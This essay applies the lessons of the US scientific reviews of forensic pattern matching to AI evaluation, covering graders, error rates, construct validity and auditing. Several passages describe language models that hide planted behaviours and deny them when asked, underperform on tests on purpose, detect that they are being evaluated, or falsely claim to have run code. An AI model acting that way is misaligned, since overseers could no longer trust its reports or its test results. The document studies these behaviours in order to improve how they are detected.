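# Lessons for AI Evaluation from the Scientific Reviews of Forensic Pattern Matching

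## Forensic pattern matching, its two US scientific reviews, and AI evaluation

In forensic pattern matching, technically called feature comparison, an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, a fired cartridge case, a hair or a bite mark, with a sample from a known person or object, and judges whether the two came from the same source. For most of a century, American courts heard such evidence while hardly anyone measured how often examiners were wrong. Two scientific reviews drew wide attention to this gap. The National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academies, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers who advise the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* in 2016.

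An AI evaluation is a test meant to support a claim about what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies, regulators and customers use these tests to decide whether to release, permit or buy a system. They face a question that forensic examiners long neglected, which is how often the test gives the wrong answer. Both reviews concern evidence in criminal courts, so applying their standards to AI is an inference, and it is stronger in some respects than in others.

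### How an examiner compares two samples

A latent print is the mark, often partial or smudged, that a finger leaves on an object. A known print is one that police take under controlled conditions, for instance at an arrest. PCAST describes the usual method of comparing them, called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). The examiner first studies the latent print and picks out the regions clear enough to use. If there is no suspect, the examiner runs the print through a database, which returns a list of people with similar prints. The examiner then compares the latent print with each candidate's print by eye. The general flow of the ridges, such as a loop or a whorl, can only rule a person out, while finer details, such as where a ridge forks, can support an identification. The examiner reaches an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, and a second examiner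 may check it. In many laboratories the second examiner checks only identifications, and knows what the first one decided.

This procedure does not specify how much agreement is enough. An expert working group that PCAST quotes found that some examiners looked for a set number of shared features, such as eight or twelve, while others used no number. Some excluded a print over a single difference that distortion could not explain, but others discounted differences if there were many similarities.

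Firearms examiners work in much the same way. Gunmakers cut spiral grooves into a barrel to spin the bullet, and the cutting tools and later wear leave small imperfections that mark the bullet. Other parts of the gun mark the cartridge case. An examiner starts with class characteristics, the features determined by the gun's design. If these differ, the examiner rules out the gun. If they agree, the examiner uses a microscope to compare the fine marks on the cartridge case from the crime scene with those on one test-fired from the suspect's gun. The professional association's standard allows an identification when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that a different source is a "practical impossibility". PCAST objected that this is circular. The FBI Laboratory responded by explaining practical impossibility in terms of sufficient agreement, so its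 answer was circular too.

PCAST calls methods like these subjective because key steps depend on human judgment, including which features to use and how similar they must be. An objective method defines its steps in enough standardized, measurable detail that a machine, or a person using little judgment, could carry them out. A subjective method can still have value. In an Australian experiment that PCAST reviewed, fingerprint experts did far better than novices. But because nobody can inspect the steps inside an examiner's head one at a time, the only way to learn whether they work is to give examiners problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

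### How DNA exposed the older methods

DNA analysis was also flawed at first. When it reached the courts in the late 1980s, people hailed it as infallible, but laboratories had no consistent rule for declaring a match and no sound way to estimate how often one would occur by chance. In *People v. Castro*, a 1989 New York murder case, the independent experts for both sides came to agree that the DNA evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists then developed proper procedures. According to PCAST, it helped that many molecular biologists used the same techniques in medicine and agriculture and had no stake in forensic tradition.

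Once DNA analysis was reliable, lawyers and laboratories could use it to check old convictions. By 2016 re-examination had exonerated 342 people, 20 of whom had been sentenced to death, and had identified 147 of the real perpetrators. According to the reviews that PCAST cites, roughly half of the convictions relied partly on expert testimony that was based on methods nobody had meaningfully tested or that made invalid claims of accuracy. Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer were convicted of separate child murders almost entirely on bite-mark testimony. Each spent more than 13 years in prison before DNA pointed to another man, who confessed to both murders. Santae Tribble served more than 20 years after an FBI analyst linked him to hairs in a stocking mask. None of the 13 hairs was his, and one came from a dog. Stephan Cowans served more than five years after two fingerprint experts matched him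 to a thumbprint that was not his.

In a 2002 study, FBI scientists also used DNA testing to recheck 80 of their own laboratory's hair comparisons in which examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable under the microscope. In nine of them, the hairs came from different people.

The exonerations prove that serious errors happened in several disciplines, but they cannot establish an error rate. They come from cases in which biological material survived and somebody pressed for a new test, and no one knows how many wrong matches there were in other cases.

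### What the two reviews concluded

Congress had asked for the 2009 review. Its central finding was that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The National Research Council committee added that most disciplines that rely on subjective matching seemed to lack the research needed to establish their limits and measure their performance. It also decided early on that a detailed assessment of each discipline was not feasible.

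That decision left work undone. In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST whether more could be done on the scientific side, and PCAST identified two gaps. Courts had no clear scientific standard for the validity of a forensic method, and specific methods needed to be evaluated against such a standard. PCAST compiled more than 2,000 papers and took advice from judges, lawyers and statisticians.

The standard has two parts, which correspond to two requirements of the federal rule on expert testimony. Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels appropriate for its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner reaches the same result again, and reproducible if different examiners reach the same result on the same samples. It is accurate if examiners get the right answer both for samples that share a source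 and for samples that do not. A method need not be perfect, but PCAST argued that its results mean little until someone has measured how often it fails.

Validity as applied means that, in the case at hand, the examiner was able to use the method reliably, actually did so, and was working on a sample of the kind that the studies covered. Doing well on DNA from one person does not show that an examiner can analyze a mixture of several people's DNA.

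For a subjective method, PCAST held, only black-box studies can establish foundational validity. A black-box study gives many examiners samples with known answers and counts their errors, without looking at how they reason. (A known answer is the true state of a test case, established independently of the method under test.) Training, experience, certification and agreement among practitioners cannot take the place of such a study. It yields two numbers:

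- false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)
- sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The false positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that examiners call a match, and the sensitivity is the share of same-source pairs that they call a match. Suppose examiners see 100 pairs of each kind and call 5 of the different-source pairs and 90 of the same-source pairs a match. Their false positive rate is 5% and their sensitivity is 90%. Either number alone can make examiners look more accurate than they are. For example, an examiner who called every pair a match would have a sensitivity of 100%, but also a false positive rate of 100%.

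A match reported without these numbers can sound far more impressive than it is. PCAST imagines an expert telling a jury that a stretch of a gene is exactly 174 units long in two DNA samples. The jury has no way of knowing that the same is true of more than 99.9% of people.

PCAST then set six criteria for a study that is meant to establish foundational validity:

1. The study uses many examiners and a large collection of samples, which represent the quality of the evidence and the populations found in real cases.
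2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with have any information about the right answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance and do not alter them after seeing the results.
4. People or organizations with no stake in the outcome conduct or oversee the study.
5. Other scientists can get the data, software and results.
6. Several separate groups carry out studies and reach similar conclusions.

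Measured against these criteria, the methods came out very differently.

| Method | PCAST's verdict in 2016 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Foundationally valid | Objective method, with measured reliability at each step |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when interpreted subjectively; valid within limits for some software | Published support reached only to three-person mixtures with at least 20% of the DNA from the minor contributor |
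| Fingerprints | Foundationally valid, with a substantial false positive rate | Two sound black-box studies, with rates that could be as high as 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 |
| Firearms | Falls short | One sound black-box study, with a rate that could be as high as 1 in 46 |
| Footwear, when matched to one particular shoe | Not valid | No appropriate black-box study |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | High false positive rates, and examiners who disagree on whether an injury is a bite at all |

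In 2016 PCAST reviewed only the studies of hair comparison that the Justice Department had cited in support of the method. In an addendum the next January, PCAST (2017) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that no empirical study established the method's validity. The FBI (2016) complained that PCAST had made up its own criteria. The Justice Department accused PCAST of overlooking relevant studies, but later told it that there were none to add.

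Fingerprint analysis passed even though one of its two studies allowed for a higher error rate than the only firearms study did, whereas firearms analysis failed because nobody had repeated the work. A finding of foundational validity therefore means that independent groups have measured a method's error rate, not that the rate is low. A court must still decide whether a method that could be wrong once in 18 times is good enough for the purpose.

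### What an AI evaluation consists of

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI agent, a model that carries out work in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, tells the truth about what it has done. Testers give the agent 200 office chores, some of them impossible because a file is missing, and keep a transcript of every action and message in each attempt. A grader reads each transcript and decides whether the agent's closing report is false. The testers have agreed beforehand that the agent passes if the grader flags no more than two transcripts. The agent passes, and the company announces that its agent reports its work honestly.

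This evaluation has five parts:

- the model, together with its instructions and tools
- the tasks, here the 200 chores
- the grader, which is the person or AI model that judges each output
- the threshold, here two flagged transcripts
- the claim, which is the sentence about honesty that the company wants people to believe

A weakness in any one of them can spoil the result. In this example, the claim is already broader than the tasks support, since a reader can learn little from office chores about how the agent would report on, say, a medical record.

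Real evaluations often have that weakness. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that instruments for measuring AI need both reliability (consistent results) and external validity (results that hold outside the test). They find that developers, buyers and policymakers still base real decisions on static benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that are poorly suited to predicting how a system will perform in use. In a count they cite, which ran to December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. They take transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals as models for better practice.

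The comparison with forensic pattern matching fits best at the grader. Some evaluations need no judgment in grading, because a program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key or run a piece of code to see whether it works. Such a grader is objective in PCAST's sense, and testers can verify it step by step. Deciding whether a report is "false" or merely careless is closer to what a fingerprint examiner does, whether the grader is a person or an AI model. Being automatic does not make an AI grader objective under PCAST's definition, which requires steps specified in measurable detail. An AI model's steps in reading a transcript are not specified that way, so an AI grader needs a black-box study just as a human one does. This is an inference from PCAST's definition, since PCAST did not consider such graders.

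### Two places to ask for an error rate

An evaluation's error rate can mean how often the grader scores a single output wrongly or how often the result of the whole test is wrong about a model. These rates can differ widely, so a low error rate for the grader doesn't guarantee a low one for the test.

If a perfectly honest agent does the same 200 chores and the grader has a false positive rate of 2%, meaning it wrongly flags one honest transcript in 50, the grader will raise four false flags on average. The agent passes only with two or fewer. If the grader's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of that is about 24%, so the test fails an honest agent roughly three times in four.

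Conversely, even if the grader never makes a mistake, the test might still pass an agent that often lies, because the chores were easier than real work and gave it little to lie about. Checking the grader would not reveal this problem.

Measuring the two rates also requires different studies. To measure the grader's error rate, testers need transcripts, some known to contain false reports and some known not to. To measure the whole test's error rate, they need models, some known to make false reports in real use and some known not to, and they count how many the test sorts correctly. Transcripts are easy to collect, but few models have had their true behaviour established by other means, so an evaluation is much more likely to come with an error rate for its grader than for its final verdict.

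Forensic science offers less help with the whole test, because courts usually want a verdict on one pair of samples, and PCAST's error rates are for such pairs. The closest forensic counterpart to a verdict on a model is the proficiency test, which measures an individual examiner's performance. PCAST noted that proficiency tests are not meant to estimate a method's error rate.

The term "black box" can also mislead here. Weidinger and colleagues recommend studying AI systems as black boxes, by their behaviour, so they apply the term to the system being measured, whereas in forensics it refers to the examiner, who does the measuring. In an evaluation that uses an AI grader, both the grader and the system being graded are black boxes.

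### Where the two fields differ

The nature of fingerprints did not change between 2011 and 2016, so a court in 2016 could still learn something from a 2011 study of examiners. AI developers replace their models every few months, and may change a model's instructions and tools in between. Weidinger and colleagues observe that people build benchmarks expecting them to be much less useful, or obsolete, within months. Such rapid change makes it hard to meet PCAST's demand for repetition by separate groups. The first sound black-box study of fingerprints appeared in 2011 and the second was finished in 2014. At that pace, an AI model would be off the market before anyone had confirmed a result about it. Evaluators could address this by validating the grader and the procedure, which can outlast any single model. Even so, a grader that works on one model's transcripts may be less accurate on those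 of its successor, which writes differently and makes different mistakes.

An AI model, unlike a cartridge case, can change in response to a test. Its developers may train it on the test questions, either on purpose or because the questions have spread across the web. The model may also detect signs that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. PCAST addressed a human version of this problem, in which examiners who know they are being tested perform differently than they do in daily casework. But PCAST's second criterion, which keeps the answers from the examiners, was not written for tests in which the object under examination can also react, as it can in an AI evaluation.

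The questions also differ in kind. Two prints either came from the same finger or did not. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately design generative AI systems to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say precisely what a test should measure and encourages vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same input can also produce different outputs. Researchers can send one pair of fingerprints to a hundred examiners and know that they all saw the same thing. They can do the same with a transcript, but it records only one of the many things the agent might have done when given the same task.

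The hardest difference is that some claims about AI safety concern harms that have never happened. A firearms researcher who needs a known answer can fire a gun and keep the cartridge case. The testers in the invented example can similarly remove a file and see whether the agent admits that it is missing. But another claim might be that a model would not help a novice build a weapon capable of killing thousands. If no model has ever given such help, sensitivity cannot be calculated, because there are no true cases to count in its denominator. Testers must then use a substitute, such as a harmless task that seems to need the same skills.

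Weidinger and colleagues argue that real-world risk can be measured without waiting for harm to occur. They note that drugs are tested in stages before patients take them and aircraft are simulated before anyone flies them, and they want monitoring after release to catch what early tests miss. These precedents are encouraging but only partly apply. Aircraft engineers can check a simulator against records of past flights, including crashes, but testers who use a harmless task as a proxy for an unprecedented catastrophe have no such record.

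## Stating the claim and finding cases with known answers

A test must give answers that could be wrong before anyone can count its errors. The company in the invented example announced that its agent reports its work honestly. Nobody can check this claim as stated, because it doesn't specify what makes a report dishonest or how many lapses would make the claim false.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim, which may concern a criterion or a construct. A criterion can be observed directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that can only be measured indirectly through indicators. The paper gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can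 also solve the textbook questions, since the techniques overlap, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. The further a claim is from what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs. A score that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, so it is often better to narrow the claim than to discard the test.

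Honesty is a construct. We can infer from this scheme that the company could replace it with the criterion that a report is false if it states that the agent completed a step it did not complete. A grader can apply this criterion to a single transcript, and the grader's answer will be right or wrong. The criterion doesn't cover misleading omissions, so the company would have to announce a result about false statements of completed work and drop the word "honestly".

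### A criterion that cannot fail

PCAST called the firearms examiners' standard of "sufficient agreement" circular. The full text, which the examiners' association issued in 2011, refers to the height, width, curvature and spacing of the ridges and furrows in a mark. Agreement is significant if it exceeds the best agreement seen between marks from different tools and is consistent with marks from the same tool. Two examiners could check each other against the standard if it included a measured value for that best agreement, but the full text, which PCAST reproduces, contains no numbers. Its last clause bases the interpretation on the examiner's training and experience, so nothing outside the examiner's own conviction could show that the standard had been misapplied.

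Other disciplines had similarly circular rules. According to the leading textbook on footwear, a single random mark can identify a shoe if, among other conditions, an experienced examiner believes it would not occur on another shoe. Agent Meagher, an FBI fingerprint specialist, testified at a hearing in a drug case later reviewed by a federal appeals court (*United States of America v. Robert Abdul Baines*, Holloway, 2009). He said that there must be no discrepancy between the two prints, but that a discrepancy with a plausible explanation does not count. Under this rule, the examiner decides which explanations are plausible.

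AI risk thresholds, the levels of capability or harm at which a developer would hold back a model, can be circular in the same way. This comparison is an inference, and the example below is invented. Suppose a developer will not release a model that gives novices "meaningful help" towards building a weapon, and its experts count help as meaningful if they consider the resulting risk unacceptable. The experts' verdict is then the only evidence that the threshold has been crossed, so no result could prove them wrong.

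Designers of AI safety benchmarks often grade harm without an outside standard. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found only 36 that distinguished between degrees of severity. The designers of 14 of those justified their scales, for instance from earlier research or industry standards. The others relied on their own ad hoc judgment or on labels generated by a language model, or gave no reason. Safety engineers, by contrast, can state an acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure and then check whether a system meets it.

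Experts can reasonably use judgment to decide how much risk to accept, because the decision depends partly on values and no experiment will settle it. The problem arises when they mix a factual prediction into that decision. The developer in the example could separate the two by predicting how many novices out of 100 would complete a harmless stand-in task with the model's help, and how many would without it. A test could then show whether the prediction was wrong, regardless of what the experts thought of the risk.

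### Whether a test measures what it names

Replacing a judgment with a score helps only if the score measures the right thing. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier legal duties. If the benchmarks do not measure that risk, the classification may mean little. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it names.

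Forensic researchers made a mistake of this kind. PCAST describes a 2012 study of 39 pairs of running shoes of the same model, all worn by one runner over eight years. The researcher showed that small differences distinguished the tread marks of different pairs. PCAST responded that objects surely differ if one looks closely enough. A court needs to know whether examiners can reliably detect the differences that matter, which a study of the shoes alone cannot show.

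For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for the same problem. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values, often had targets without an agreed definition, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also warn of hidden subtasks. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, so a model may fail a reasoning test because it formats its answers badly. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

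Their review covers what benchmark designers wrote. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check how the benchmarks behave. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts do. Safety benchmarks of the same concept often agreed only weakly, and capability benchmarks often agreed as strongly between concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, as within them. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of social bias, agreed more with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore make its model better at reasoning and appear to have made it less biased.

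Two benchmarks may measure different and equally legitimate aspects of bias, so weak agreement between them does not prove that either is bad. Strong agreement also proves little by itself, since Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. They also had no validated benchmark to compare against, because few if any exist.

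The grader of agents' reports needs a similar check, though this is again an inference. It might be detecting clumsy writing, which could be more common in false reports, rather than falsehood itself. Testers can find out by giving it some badly written truthful reports and some polished false ones.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

One demonstration is enough to show that a model can produce working instructions for a dangerous task, provided that testers can reproduce the result and have not mistaken nonsense for success. It does not show how often the model would do so in ordinary use. If the model fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the test rarely misses capabilities that models have.

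Kaur (2026) gives a numerical example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but the arithmetic is easy to check.) Suppose a testing campaign draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Finding no harmful output is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, so it is good evidence of safety. If the campaign instead draws harmful output from 85% of safe models, finding none is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. If it succeeds equally often with both, finding none is no evidence either way. Readers therefore need testers to report how often their attacks succeed on safe models as well as on unsafe ones.

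The same reasoning applies to how often a model misbehaves. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate p and a rate half as high. If testers run n independent prompts and see no failures, they should multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, the results are as follows:

| Higher failure rate | Lower failure rate | Odds of the higher rate after a clean run |
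|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | Fall to about 7% of what they were |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Fall to 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Fall to about 97% |

A test run with no failures is evidence that common failures are absent. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean run is even stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be. But a clean run is almost no evidence against rare failures, which include the catastrophes that people most want to rule out. These conclusions assume that the prompts resemble real use and that the grader detects failures.

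Forensic matches fall on the harder side of this divide, because an examiner who says that a bullet came from one particular gun is also claiming that no other gun made the marks, which is a claim of absence. Fingerprint experts defended their own claim of absence with a survey that Holloway describes. The FBI asked agencies in all 50 states, Canada and the United Kingdom whether they had ever linked one crime-scene print to two different people, and none had. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the agencies were to notice a second match, and an agency that has already found one match has little reason to keep looking.

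### Errors that never come to light

Meagher made the same mistake and also gave a number. He first testified that the method of fingerprint identification had zero error, and attributed any mistakes to individual practitioners. He then said that the FBI had made about one erroneous identification every 11 years while making about a million identifications a year. The FBI's supposed error rate of "one per every 11 million cases" comes from this testimony. He also acknowledged that the FBI kept no statistics from which anyone could calculate its analysts' error rates.

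As PCAST observed, the figure is valid only if every error had come to light. In casework, nobody normally knows independently who left the print. A wrong match may lead to a conviction, which then seems to confirm the match. When the FBI Laboratory later gave examiners prints with known answers, it found error rates of roughly one in several hundred. The two figures have different denominators, since Meagher divided by all identifications and the false positive rate is a share of the pairs that do not match. The bigger problem is his numerator, which includes only the mistakes that somebody discovered.

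Holloway acknowledged in the appeals court's opinion that some errors may never have surfaced, because defence lawyers can rarely afford their own experts and the law makes it hard to reopen a conviction. The court still called the known error rate, which Baines's lawyers had not challenged, "impressively low" and held that it strongly supported admitting the evidence.

A company that defends its AI system by saying there have been no known incidents in deployment may be repeating this mistake. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 reports in a month and 100 of them are false. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that a user will notice each false report and complain, there is a 61% chance that the company will hear of none and could truthfully say it knows of no incidents.

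The comparison with fingerprints holds for harms that victims do not notice, such as a believable false report, but not for harms that they do. If an agent deletes a customer's database, somebody will probably complain, so a long period of heavy use without such complaints is evidence that this seldom happens. A company can also often check a random sample of its agent's past work, whereas the FBI could not go back and learn who had touched a window frame. The monitoring after release that Weidinger and colleagues recommend is informative about the harms it would catch, and a company that cites its monitoring record should estimate how often the monitoring would catch a harm.

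### Experience, accreditation and consensus

Examiners have often offered their experience in place of an error rate. PCAST accepted that experience may qualify a surgeon to judge whether another doctor acted properly. But how often two different guns leave similar marks is a factual question that an examiner cannot answer from casework. Because examiners seldom learn which of their matches were wrong, they cannot easily correct their mistakes and may repeat the same error for decades.

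PCAST remarked that pseudosciences also have certification, accreditation, written protocols and codes of ethics. It cited an estimate that at least 50 major laboratories reported fraud, failed proficiency tests or other serious failures between 2005 and 2011, and that 28 of them were nationally accredited. Accreditation therefore does not guarantee reliable work, though it may still help, since the estimate does not compare how often accredited and unaccredited laboratories failed.

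Courts found consensus more persuasive. The judges in the Baines case gave weight to the "overwhelming acceptance" of fingerprint analysis among experts, even though they recognized that law enforcement dominated the field and that few disinterested experts took part. PCAST gave such agreement little weight and observed that bite-mark examiners also defend bite-mark analysis.

The equivalents in AI evaluation, again by inference, would be a testing firm's reputation, a certificate for its procedures or a benchmark's popularity. These can help show that testers followed a procedure carefully, which bears on validity as applied, but not that the procedure gives the right answers. BBQ-accuracy is a reason not to infer correctness from popularity. Showing that a procedure gives the right answers requires cases whose answers are already known.

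### Where known answers can come from

The most obvious way to get known answers is to have several people label the same outputs. Their disagreements are useful because they show how vague or difficult the question is. Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. The expert reviewers used a shared codebook, and their average agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If experts differ this much over what a published paper contains, people who label an agent's reports as honest or dishonest will probably differ too.

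When labellers agree, their answers are reproducible, but they may all be wrong. Holloway recalls that four experienced examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombing to a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, while the Spanish authorities correctly insisted that it was not his. Labels are more likely to be correct when the labellers have information that the grader lacks. For example, a person who can open the agent's files can judge whether its report is true better than one who reads only the transcript.

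A program can check some tasks mechanically, by running code or redoing a sum. Testers can also start from a case they have verified and change one fact, so that they know exactly what is wrong. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tried this on the free version of ChatGPT with a verified set of chemistry results and five altered copies. When asked to evaluate the results, the model caught three of the five errors. It caught the other two after the user remarked that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. In one of these two cases, it noticed the mistaken unit but still got the corrected calculation wrong, so finding an error and repairing it need separate scores. The model also raised speculative doubts about the correct version, which a test with only flawed cases would have missed.

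This was a tiny pilot. Lavinda scored the answers alone, knowing which version was which, and some of the copies differed from the original in more than one respect. We can learn almost nothing about ChatGPT's accuracy from three out of five, but the design is worth copying, though its mechanical checks work only where a fact settles the question. For example, a program can establish that a file is missing, but not whether a vague sentence about the file was meant to mislead.

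### Models with planted behaviours

To check an evaluation's conclusion about a whole model, researchers need models whose true behaviour they know. They can make such models themselves. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, and other people or AI agents try to find it.

In the early versions, human teams did the searching. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these games from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, teams had to pick out models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' outputs alone was not enough. People can play such a game only once with a given model, because afterwards they know the answer.

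Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test for automated investigators. They trained each of 56 versions of an open language model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent questioned a model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

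The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary conversation. Adding the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped with some models but did not match that result. Success also depended heavily on the behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the agent detected an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

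These figures are sensitivities, and fairly generous ones, since the agent had ten guesses and knew that there was something to find. There is no false positive rate because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so an agent that reported a problem in every model would never have been wrong about whether one existed. Models without problems are also hard to obtain, because researchers would have to show that nothing is wrong with them. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that the original model already had, so an agent could discover a real problem and get no credit for it.

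Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, came closer to a proper set of negatives. They trained five models that misbehave only in narrow circumstances, and paired each with a similarly trained control that lacked the misbehaviour. Ten established probing techniques failed to distinguish the models from their controls. The researchers then briefly trained the models and controls further on open examples of the suspected behaviour, adjusting only a small part of each. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour picked it up more readily than its control. Kane and colleagues caution that they have not established false positive or false negative rates, and that an auditor using the method must already suspect a particular behaviour.

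### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted behaviours matters only if it helps predict the rate for behaviours that nobody planted. It may not, because planted and natural behaviours arise differently. Firearms researchers hardly face this problem, since a cartridge case fired in a laboratory gets its marks in the same way as one fired at a crime scene.

The closer forensic parallel is a study Lockheed Martin carried out for the FBI. A computer compared 50,000 fingerprints with one another, then repeated the comparison with simulated crime-scene prints, each made by extracting about a fifth of a clean print. The study estimated that the chance of confusing two people was almost zero. Holloway notes that another appeals court found the simulated prints to be poor approximations of real ones and gave the study little weight.

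Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. But they also trained their models not to confess, and a model with a natural quirk may have had no such training. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models whose training made them easiest to audit, and in 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a natural fault, so neither figure can be used as an estimate of the chance of catching one.

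A planted behaviour may also fail to take hold. An investigator who then finds nothing is right, but a careless scorer would record a miss. Testers should therefore confirm that the behaviour occurs before they count the model as a known case. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their main models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the original did. Kane and colleagues used smaller models released with AuditBench. They first filtered these by how clearly each showed its behaviour, then tested their method on seven.

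Kane and colleagues also tried their method on natural behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express apparent distress after several exchanges, and the method distinguished it from two models that do not. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, much like the false reports in the invented example. After training 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen showed 64% as much of this behaviour as it did after full training. For two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

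This is the best sign so far that a method developed on planted behaviours can work on natural ones, but it rests on two models. The known answers are also uncertain, because Kane and colleagues treated the outbursts and the drug advice as absent after an earlier large search found no prompts that triggered them, and no one knows how often that search misses. Until there are more natural cases, the safest course is to test an auditing method on models trained in many different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend. This suggests that testers should also report the detection rate for each kind of model separately, because an average would depend on how many easy models they included.

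### An invented example with 1,200 transcripts

Checking a grader is easier than checking a verdict on a whole model. As a hypothetical example of the data for checking a grader, suppose testers collect 1,200 transcripts of agents doing office chores whose results a program can check, for instance by testing whether a file exists or a calculation is correct. The testers count a final report as false if the agent claims to have completed a step that the program finds undone. By this rule, 1,000 of the reports are truthful and 200 are false.

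The grader reads each transcript without seeing the program's findings. It can flag the report as false, clear it or leave it undecided.

| Known answer | Flagged as false | Cleared | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful report | 12 | 788 | 200 | 1,000 |
| False report | 150 | 20 | 30 | 200 |

The 12 truthful reports that the grader flagged and the 20 false ones that it cleared are mistakes, and anyone with the program's findings can confirm them. The 230 undecided transcripts are harder to classify, and the grader's error rate depends on how the testers count them. The testers chose to include five truthful reports for each false one, so the table doesn't show how often agents file false reports in real use.

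## Choosing test items and setting the limits of the result

Even a test with known answers can make whoever takes it look better than they are. If the 200 false reports in the invented example are unusually blatant, the grader may catch most of them but miss subtler ones in real use. Firearms researchers had this problem because many of their tests were easier than casework.

### Why closed-set tests made examiners look better

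In a closed-set test, the right match is always among the options. PCAST examined four firearms studies with this design. In the largest, 440 examiners each received 15 bullets, along with two test-fired bullets from each of ten gun barrels rifled one after another. All 15 bullets came from those ten barrels, and the examiners had to match each bullet to its barrel. Of their 6,600 answers, seven were inconclusive and the rest were right.

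Barrels made in succession should be hard to tell apart, so this was a real achievement. But every bullet came from one of the guns in the test, so the examiners only had to find the barrel with the most similar marks. They never had to decide whether those marks were similar enough. That decision is crucial in casework, because the police may seize the wrong person's gun, and its marks may still look fairly similar to those on the bullet. An examiner who ranks marks perfectly but accepts too weak a resemblance would score 100% on a closed-set test and could still help to convict that person.

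Examiners can guess that a set is closed even if nobody tells them. Researchers in one of the four studies acknowledged that participants could have assumed this from the answer sheet. PCAST added that examiners who keep finding strong matches will become more confident that every sample has one.

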